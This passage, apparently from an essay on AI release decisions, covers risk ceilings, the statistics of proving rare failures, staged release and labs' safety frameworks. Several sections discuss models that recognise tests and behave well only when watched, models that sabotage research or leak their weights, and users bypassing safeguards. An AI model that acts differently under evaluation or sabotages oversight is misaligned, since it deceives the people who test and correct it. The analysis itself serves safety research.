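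But, as with the break-even risks, the choice of ceiling doesn't matter when every ceiling leads to the same decision. Anyone who believes Hinton's estimate should find the risk too high under every ceiling, official or derived. Someone who puts the annual risk at one in ten million would allow release under a ceiling based on the US nuclear goal and forbid it under Russell's. Their decision depends on the ceiling, so they should want to know who chose it and why.

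### The incentive to estimate low

A developer whose system is just above the ceiling has a strong motive to lower its estimate of the risk. That estimate depends on the share of candidate systems that are harmful, which is hard to check. Suppose the developer persuades the regulator that this share is 0.5% when it is really 1%. Under a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 for each released system, the release threshold then rises from −1.31 to −0.96. The share of safe systems that are released rises from 10% to 17%, and the share of harmful systems that are released more than triples, from 1 in 2,100 to about 1 in 650.

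The Oxford respondents agreed that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold, and their agreement (1.44) was among the strongest in the survey. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* warns against rules that invite "fake low probabilities". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that developers already cite speculative thresholds nobody can verify, because society has never settled on an acceptable level of risk from AI.

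Developers can manipulate expected utility calculations in the same way, so whichever method is used, someone other than the developer should make the estimate. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that food and drug makers aren't allowed to be the only judges of their own products' safety. They want independent bodies to help set AI thresholds as well as check them. A regulator could also cap the test's error rate instead of the probability of catastrophe, so that the developer gains nothing by understating how common harmful systems are. But the regulator would then no longer be limiting the probability of catastrophe, which is what it cares about.

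### Total risk or added risk?

A ceiling on *total* risk can rule out every option. Suppose models that rivals have already released create a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and a new defensive system would cut that to 1 in 2,000. If the ceiling is 1 in 10,000, the regulator can't permit either releasing the system or withholding it. The rule then needs a fallback, and the natural one is to choose the option with the lowest risk.

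A ceiling on *added* (marginal) risk avoids this by counting only the risk that the release adds. The defensive system passes because its added risk is negative. But the added risk depends on what the developer compares the release with, and Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use inconsistent baselines. If each new model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, the permitted risk can double roughly every seven releases.

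Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope. They object most strongly when developers justify an open-weight release by pointing to earlier ones, because nobody can withdraw those and the baseline can only rise. Comparing each model with what people could do without AI keeps the baseline roughly fixed. This will sometimes make a release look more harmful than it is, since attackers may already be able to get the same help from a rival model. I would accept that error in a rule for all developers, because a baseline that includes existing models lets each developer use the others' releases as an excuse for its own.

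### Dividing a ceiling between dangers and releases

A regulator may want to divide one overall limit into smaller ones to control the combined risk of many releases, as aviation does by splitting its target among 100 failure conditions. Raman and colleagues, following Koessler, similarly advise developers to make a threshold stricter when it covers fewer of the possible dangers or a shorter period.

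Aircraft engineers can roughly estimate the number of failure conditions because they know what the parts of an aircraft do. Nobody has a comparable list of failure conditions for a general-purpose model, or knows how many such models developers will release in the next ten years. If a regulator plans for 100 combinations of danger and release and there turn out to be 1,000, each can meet its own limit while the total risk reaches ten times the intended ceiling.

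## Checking whether a system falls below the ceiling

Checking that a system falls below a ceiling of one in a billion takes ten million times as much testing as checking a ceiling of one in a hundred. This follows from the *rule of three* in statistics.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

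e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a catastrophic failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate of such failures is at most 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce a run like that less than 5% of the time. Showing that a system meets a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per trial therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. For aviation's ceiling of one in a billion per flight hour, it takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation.

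The test also rejects many systems that fall below the ceiling. If the ceiling is 1 failure in 10,000 trials, a system that fails once in 100,000 has a tenth of the allowed failure rate, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. Allowing one failure would reduce the chance of a false rejection to about 8%, but the regulator would need about 47,000 trials to keep the same confidence.

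These figures apply to a ceiling per trial, whereas a ceiling on catastrophe usually covers a whole release. Suppose a model will answer a billion prompts and the ceiling for its release is a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe per prompt then has to be below 1 in 10 trillion. By the rule of three, the developer needs 30 trillion clean prompts to show this, 30,000 times as many as the model will ever answer. Fewer trials are needed if only a few prompts could lead to a catastrophe. If just 1,000 of the billion will come from people able to carry out an attack, 30 million clean trials of that kind are enough, but the developer has to know what those people will ask.

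### Why more testing was never going to be enough

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and they note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

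Fixing bugs along the way doesn't rescue the method. Butler and Finelli looked at an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after its sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion target. The last of those bugs would show up so rarely that finding it alone would take about 340,000 years. (The match with the aviation figure is a coincidence.)

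Engineers also cannot simply combine several weaker safeguards. Three safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 attempts would fail together once in a billion only if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish such independence at failure rates this low for separately written versions of a program. The same worry applies to an AI developer who stacks a filter, a monitor and a model trained to refuse. If one attack in 100,000 exploits a weakness that all three share, the combined failure rate is at least 1 in 100,000, and ruling out a shared weakness that common would take around 300,000 trials without a failure.

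Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that requirements for the most critical software often lie at or beyond the limits of the state of the art. Building good enough software is difficult, but the obstacle is more often demonstrating that it is good enough. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

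AI developers have an advantage over the builders of flight computers because they can run thousands of copies of a model, faster than anyone will use it. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a system that receives one input a day would take only 1.32 years if each test took a tenth of a second. But they point out that someone has to judge whether each output is correct, which may take much longer than producing it. A tester can quickly see that a model has refused a request for help with a weapon, but needs much longer to find out whether a long technical answer would have helped.

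### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three uses only the test results. Engineers usually know more, such as how earlier versions performed, and Bayes' rule lets them include that knowledge. They first need a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing starts. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and assumptions that nobody can justify may produce dangerously unsound reasoning.

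Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a system's failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and want to be 95% confident that it is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The number of trials they need depends on how they assign the remaining 10% probability, which their original belief doesn't specify. If they assign it to a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 750 trials without a failure are enough, because a system that bad would probably have failed by then. If they assign it to a rate just above 1 in 10,000, they need about 8,300.

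*Conservative Bayesian inference*, described in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), searches all the priors that fit the engineers' partial knowledge and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. The engineers only have to state what they believe, such as "90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000", and no other assumption counts in their favour. In the example, they need 8,300 clean trials, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. If they started with 50% confidence, they would need about 33,000, and with 10%, about 57,000.

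This substantially reduces the operating time needed, but not nearly enough for the strictest ceilings. Engineers who are initially 90% confident that a system is ten times better than aviation's ceiling would still need about 95,000 years of failure-free operation instead of 340,000. They would also need evidence to justify that initial confidence. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies how to treat an expert's claim about a probability when the expert isn't certain of it. If an expert is 99% confident that a failure probability is below 1 in 100,000 but can't rule out any higher probability, the overall probability of failure could, in the worst case, be slightly above 1%.

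Researchers first developed conservative methods for software such as nuclear protection systems, where testers expect to see no failures. Since AI systems do fail in use, researchers have extended these methods to self-driving cars with some failures on record. Updates cause another difficulty, because a changed system is strictly a new one with no record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that carries over evidence from before a change, assuming the change was an improvement. This assumption is reasonable for a small repair to a braking system, but much harder to defend for a language model after another round of training, which can alter behaviour unintentionally.

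### Assumptions that fail for AI

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. A developer's test prompts come from its staff, contractors and automated tools, while some users will deliberately search for whatever the developer missed. If dangerous prompts are 20 times as common in use as they were in testing, 30,000 clean trials support a ceiling of only about 1 in 500.

It is harder to notice when tests aren't independent. Suppose a test set of 30,000 prompts consists of 300 requests, each worded 100 ways, and the model treats every version of a request alike. The developer has then effectively run only 300 trials, which support a ceiling of 1 in 100. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to correlated tests by adding a second unknown, the chance that a test fails when the one before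 it failed.

The third assumption is that the system behaves the same way when it detects a test. This is hardly an issue for ordinary software such as an autopilot, which can't detect that it is in a simulator, but language models can recognise some tests, as Kaur noted. In a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, warned that this ability may weaken the results of alignment tests. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and recognises 99.9% of them. Only 30 of the 30,000 trials then provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and they support a ceiling of about 1 in 10. If it recognises every test, a clean record of any length provides no such evidence.

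### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

Researchers can learn more from each trial by estimating how likely the model was to fail, rather than recording only whether it did. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a model's answers to the same prompt vary. (The lead author is Erik Jones of Anthropic, not the economist Charles Jones.) A prompt that has produced only refusals may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. Researchers can estimate it by repeating the prompt many times, or calculate it for a particular answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

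Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and these turn out to grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that one prompt in *n* reaches. For large *n*, the method assumes that

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*b*)

where *C* and *b* are constants. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. To estimate the constants, the researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest results in the test set, after a transformation that turns the curve into a line.

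Suppose, for example, that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 reaches 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, from −8 to −6. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, one prompt in 10,000 will reach 10^−4.5 and one in 100,000 will reach about 10^−3.4, or roughly 1 in 2,400. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts, and probably saw no harmful answer, can therefore predict that a much larger release will include prompts that elicit harmful answers fairly often.

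Jones and colleagues tried this on two Claude models and their base models, using requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. This improvement is important because a low forecast makes a false release more likely.

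However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. A developer could tolerate errors this large when deciding which weaknesses to fix first, but they are a serious problem for a regulator who wants to know whether a risk is above or below 1 in 10,000.

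Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast based on ten results is sensitive to which prompts were in the test set, and that a small set may not show how the extreme tail behaves. They also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Data from a trial with real users would help meet that assumption, but not if usage changes later. In the chemical and biological tests, the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers as real attackers would.

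The forecasts remained accurate across as much as a thousandfold increase in prompts, but going from 1,000 test prompts to the billions that deployed models handle each day is an increase of a millionfold or more. The method can also forecast only behaviours that somebody has already defined. It reduces the problem of sample size, which leaves the developer more dependent on the argument connecting the tests to the catastrophe.

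### When the argument itself may be wrong

Any calculated risk assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made an arithmetical mistake. If the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the calculated risk, the calculation reveals little about the real one. The full probability has two parts:

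P(catastrophe) = P(sound argument) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed argument) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind that figure is wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is. The possible error adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. The total risk is therefore about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. Even if the calculated risk were zero, the total would barely change.

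Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10^−40. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a low overall estimate, because the chance of a mistake in the physics is far greater.

But a system can still be safe when the argument for its safety is flawed. If CERN's safety review contained an error, the collider might still have been harmless, as most experiments are. If the risk given a flaw is one in a million instead of 1%, the total in the example above falls to about 1 in 500 million. So the result depends on how dangerous we would consider the system without the argument, and people who disagree about that will still disagree after doing the calculation.

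In the running example this figure is known, because 1% of candidates are harmful. A system that scores −1.31 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful if the test works. Now suppose that, whatever the score, there is a 1% chance that it carries no information, perhaps because the system recognised the test. The chance of harm at −1.31 roughly doubles, to 1 in 5,000. A 1% chance of a useless score, multiplied by the 1% of candidates that are harmful, contributes 1 in 10,000 alone, so no score can bring a system below a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. If the chance of a useless score is 0.5%, a system can be released if it scores below −1.65, but only about one safe system in 20 is released, compared with one in ten when the test is certain to work.

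Adding a second argument can help more than making the first more precise. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. In the one-in-a-billion example, this lowers the total risk from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 90 million. Some assessments combine tests of a model's abilities, tests of its intentions and safeguards around it in the hope of a similar reduction, but an undetected ability to deceive could undermine all three at once.

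### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders scrutinised an assessment of this kind in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. The argument is effectively a safety case with eight main claims. Anthropic claimed, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other forms of misalignment. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, including models that recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and abilities that change suddenly as models grow.

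*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity-focused commentary, noted that the misalignment rating had risen from "very low" to "low". It also noted that Anthropic had found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content, and had revised its earlier assessment of some chemical and biological risks for the worse. This is the kind of mistake that Ord and colleagues describe, because an argument that relied on the filters had been weaker during those eleven months than Anthropic knew.

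In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its success in training the models to behave well.

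They nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Bayes' rule shows how someone can consistently agree with a conclusion while rejecting the evidence for it. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance that the risk is high. If a reassuring report is 90% likely when the risk is low and 60% likely when it is high, reading one should lower the reader's estimate only to about 7%. The reader still thinks the risk is probably low, but mostly for reasons they had before reading the report. For the estimate to fall to 1 in 1,000, a reassuring report would have to be more than 100 times as likely when the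 risk is low as when it is high.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Outside reviewers working under these terms can find gaps in an argument, but they can't tell whether the company left something out of both versions of the report.

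Evidence that a model is too weak to do serious damage also stops applying once a stronger model arrives, whereas evidence that it behaves well might carry over to its successor. METR had much wider access when it examined a different part of the report, on the risks of AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

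## Delaying or staging a release

If the evidence doesn't show whether a system falls below a ceiling, the developer can wait for better evidence, or release the system to a few users first and monitor the results. Both options carry risks, and whether they help depends on what happens during the delay or the limited release.

### The value of keeping a choice open

The economic argument for waiting comes from decisions about wild land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher pointed out that an owner who preserves a tract of land this year can still develop it next year, but an owner who develops it can't change their mind. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model with two periods. The owner chooses in the first period, then learns at the start of the second how much each use of the land is worth. If the land is still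 intact, its option value is:

option value = average value of choosing after learning the facts − value of the choice that looks best on average now

This can't be negative, because someone who learns the facts is free to ignore them.

In the running example, suppose a safe release is worth 1 unit, a rejection 0 and a false release −20. Releasing a candidate untested gains 0.79 units on average. Waiting for the test and using the best release threshold for these values (1.80) gains 0.87. The option value is therefore 0.08, and the developer should wait if the delay loses less than that.

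If a false release causes a loss of 99 units, the option value rises to 0.68, because release and rejection look equally good before the test and the score is very likely to affect the decision. For larger losses, the option value falls again, to 0.28 units per candidate at a loss of 1,000 and almost nothing at a million, matching the savings from testing computed earlier. So people who think a catastrophe is vastly worse than a lost benefit have little reason to wait for this test, though they might wait for a much better one.

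According to the OECD, option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has option value only because waiting brings information, so a developer who shelves a model for six months without planning any tests gains none. The OECD also notes that lost benefits can be irreversible, as when patients die while a useful medical system is on hold.

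Kaivanto adds the option value to the loss from a false release, because that mistake removes the chance to decide later with a better test. Adding it lowers the release threshold.

### Why expecting to learn can favour speed

The argument is less clear when a decision can be partly undone. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) imagine people consuming something that may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on their total exposure over two periods. They compare two societies that face the same risk, but only one expects to learn more before the second period. That society might consume less now in case the news is bad, or more now because it will know when to cut back.

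Which effect is stronger depends partly on *prudence*, a measure of how much more people save when their future becomes more uncertain. Gollier and colleagues find that expecting to learn justifies more caution today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For the utility functions in Jones's model, risk aversion at consumption *c* is γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Economists usually assume γ is above 1, in which case the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more now.

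Irreversibility tends to reduce early consumption. In one simulation with γ at 0.5, better information lowered first-period consumption from 10 to 4. When people also couldn't reduce the exposure they had already built up, consumption fell below 2. With γ at 2, the effects of better information and irreversibility opposed each other, so more information could either raise or lower consumption.

Arrow and Fisher's argument applies to an all-or-nothing release that nobody can reverse. If a developer can shrink or withdraw a service at will, the prospect of better tests may not be a reason to start small.

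### Comparing the risks without utilities

A developer can also compare waiting with immediate release on safety alone, without assigning the catastrophe a numeric cost. In the running example, releasing an untested candidate carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. Suppose the developer instead waits for the test and releases only if the result is below −0.16, the threshold computed earlier for a cost ratio of 1,000. About 1.6% of harmful systems would pass, so the risk falls to 1% × 1.6%, or about 0.016%, assuming a rejected system does no damage.

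Waiting is therefore safer than releasing now if the delay itself adds less than about 0.98 percentage points of risk. If it adds 0.1 points a month, perhaps because a rival may release something dangerous, the developer can wait almost ten months.

Some of this reduction comes from releasing fewer systems. A threshold of −0.16 rejects 56% of safe systems, and a developer could already cut the risk from 1% to 0.44% today by rejecting 56% of all candidates at random. To separate this effect from that of a better test, the table keeps the threshold at −0.16 for weaker tests, so that they reject the same share of safe systems.

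| Test's discriminability | Risk from release after waiting | Waiting is safer if the delay adds less than | Reduction due to the test's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016% | 0.98 points | 0.42 points |
| 1 | 0.12% | 0.88 points | 0.31 points |
| 0.5 | 0.26% | 0.74 points | 0.18 points |
| 0 | 0.44% | 0.56 points | None |

Even when a test is worthless, waiting for its results looks much safer than releasing immediately. This is only because the developer rejects most systems after the test, which it could have done without waiting.

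This comparison can't show whether the extra safety is worth the lost benefit. If rejecting a system carries no risk, rejecting every candidate today is even safer than waiting, and the only reason to wait is to keep a chance of the benefit. Choosing to wait still requires deciding how much risk to accept for that chance.

### The "wait and monitor" zone

Kaivanto's "amber light" is the advice that regulators wait and monitor when the costs fall between the two corner solutions, which are to reject everything immediately and to release everything immediately. By the closeness criterion described earlier, the amber zone in the running example covers every case where a false release is between about one fifteenth and 150,000 times as costly as a false rejection.

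The zone shrinks with a weaker test. If *d* is 1 instead of 2, it runs only from about 4 to 2,300, and if *d* is zero it disappears. Regulators with weak tests have the most to learn, but the basic model covers a single date, so the zone shows only whether *today's* test can change the decision. To account for a better test next year, the regulator has to add the option value separately.

Kaivanto uses the amber zone to explain regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials. Britain's financial regulator popularised the term in 2016, and by 2024 there were 142 active sandboxes worldwide. A trial usually lasts about six months. The regulator limits its length and scale, which limits the damage and keeps the cost ratio inside the amber zone. The regulator and the firm then learn what the errors would cost, and the firm can change its product or business model before a wider release.

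A smaller trial limits the damage but also brings smaller benefits, so its cost ratio isn't necessarily lower. The ratio falls if rejecting the trial would also mean losing the later product. Suppose a full release has a ratio of a million, and a trial caps the damage at 1% of the full amount, but rejecting the trial would still mean losing the whole product. The trial's ratio is then 10,000, well inside the zone.

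Kaivanto doubts that sandboxes suit general-purpose models, partly because the models have open-ended uses. People can also run some of these models on their own computers, and the models spread easily across borders. AI assistants may be able to reach any system connected to the internet, so a trial limited to one country or a few months may not limit the damage. Kaivanto concludes that sandboxes for such models would need a different theoretical basis. Developers can still limit who uses a model they host, even if they can't predict what those people will do with it.

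### When staging works

Suppose a developer starts with 1% of the intended users. A harmful system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe at this stage and is certain to cause one at full scale. The first stage also has a 90% chance of revealing the danger in time for the developer to withdraw the system. With one candidate in a hundred harmful, the total risk is:

1% × (1% + 99% × 10%) ≈ 0.11%

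Staging the release carries about a ninth of the 1% risk of releasing to everyone at once. This reduction depends on the harm growing with exposure, showing early and being reversible. The risk returns to 1% if a single copy is enough to cause the catastrophe, no warning appears, or the developer can't withdraw the system.

The warning also has to come from something less severe than a catastrophe. By the rule of three, if a first stage covers 1% of eventual use without a catastrophe, there could still be about 300 catastrophes at full scale. Developers therefore have to watch for more common problems, such as failed attacks, and hope that these are a good guide to the worst cases.

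Publishing a model's weights fails the reversibility condition, because the developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Hosting the model first can reveal some problems while the developer can still decide against publishing, but it doesn't make publication reversible. If someone steals the weights during an earlier stage, the developer can no longer choose whether to release them.

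Staging can also start too late. A developer's engineers may use a model to write code or run experiments long before any customer sees it. If the model leaks its weights or sabotages the developer's safeguards during that time, limiting the number of customers would not prevent the harm. The developer would have to treat internal use as the first stage and test the model before it begins.

A small first stage may not reveal whether people will use a system to build biological weapons. One capable attacker among millions of users may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a random 1% of users will probably not include that person. Even if it does, building a weapon may take longer than the trial. The developer can keep attackers out by vetting the first users, but the first stage then provides little evidence about what attackers would do.

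### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and withheld it from everyone else. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic explained that no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. The partners maintained important software, so they could start repairing it before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also planned to refine new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, according to a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*.

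The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Anthropic also scanned open-source software. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious, and found that about 91% were real and 62% were serious. Repairs were much slower. Maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down its reports.

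This delay also allowed time to repair software, which makes a later release less dangerous even if nobody learns anything new about the model. Option value leaves out this benefit. But the benefit depends on flaws actually being repaired, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the data "fishy" because so few flaws had patches. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic had a good reason for some secrecy, since describing unrepaired flaws would help attackers, but the secrecy prevented outsiders from checking how much the delay had achieved.

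On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, which limited how long holding back could help. It also said it had not yet developed the safeguards it needed for general release.

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a model of the same class "made safe for general use". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its new guardrails were good enough. The results Anthropic had published from the limited stage were mostly about finding and repairing flaws, so they are good evidence that defenders could use the model but weak evidence that the guardrails would stop an attacker.

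Within days, Anthropic took Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 offline to comply with a US government order that barred foreign nationals from using them. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that on 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic could not have withdrawn the models if it had published their weights, because it would no longer have controlled access to them.

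### GPT-5.6

OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models on the same day, at the government's request. Only customers approved by the administration could use Sol, the strongest model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI still chose a phased release, partly because benchmarks can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

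OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards prevented misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work. It objected to making government approval the normal process, because that process keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) dates general availability to 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

A thirteen-day release to approved customers is long enough to discover that a filter often blocks ordinary programming, because legitimate users will notice and complain. It is a poor test of misuse, because these customers have little reason to attack the safeguards and a serious attacker may need longer. OpenAI had to rely more on attacks by testers and on automated attacks, which used more than 700,000 GPU hours, for evidence about misuse.

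Both companies have since used partial release as more than a short first stage. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI would release its Astra model broadly but reserve its full cyber abilities for a limited group of testers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes a similar split. The public can use Fable 5.2, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards. Anyone who bypasses those safeguards in Fable 5.2 may therefore gain the abilities Anthropic meant to restrict.

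## The rules AI companies use to release or hold back a model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, but none sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. They test what a model can do, and if it reaches a level of ability listed in the rules, they require safeguards and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company's own leaders usually decide whether the argument is good enough.

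### Capability thresholds

These levels are capability thresholds. Companies use them in place of limits on risk because a model's abilities are easier to test than the probability of a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to choose an acceptable risk first and then work out the matching level of ability, but companies tend to start with the ability. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each "Critical Capability Level" at the minimum ability a model would need for one of them.

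OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent analysis, lists what a model must do to count as High. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons. The companies define their thresholds for these weapons as follows:

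| Threshold | What the model can do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats | The tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, Critical | Help groups with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons | No stated baseline |
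| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The stated baselines are fixed, so a rival's new model can't make these thresholds harder to reach. This avoids the slippery slope that Raman and colleagues warned about, at least when the company decides whether a model needs safeguards.

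A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI holds back a High model only until it has enough safeguards, and requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. A false alarm does less harm when it leads to safeguards instead of rejection. In the running example, a regulator who considers a false release 1,000 times as bad as a false rejection rejects every system that scores above −0.16. Suppose the regulator could instead require a safeguard that always prevents the catastrophe and reduces the benefit by 5%. A false alarm would then do a twentieth as much harm, and the best threshold would fall to −1.65. About 95% of safe systems would need the safeguard, but the regulator could release all of them. Real safeguards sometimes fail, so the calculation shows only that the threshold for adding safeguards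 should be lower than the one for rejection.

Treating everything below the threshold as safe can also be dangerous. Google DeepMind considers the risk from a model acceptable if the model reaches none of the listed levels. If a company in the running example accepted every system that scores below 1, those systems would still have, on average, about a 1 in 530 chance of being harmful. Google DeepMind partly addresses this with "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026, it also added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for harms that are significant but not severe.

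Thresholds are especially hard to define for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers its threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years of progress happen in one, and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, models that normally improve ninefold in a year would instead improve 81-fold (9 × 9).

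Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026, and admits it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision deals with AI tools that only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose progress without AI tools fell from ninefold to threefold a year, and the tools brought it back to ninefold. Progress would be twice as fast as without them, since two years of threefold progress would happen in one (3 × 3 = 9), but no faster than before the slowdown. Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating.

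That makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration. But a model that does much of a company's research could also sabotage that research, however fast the field is moving. Anthropic covers sabotage with a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets.

### Safety cases

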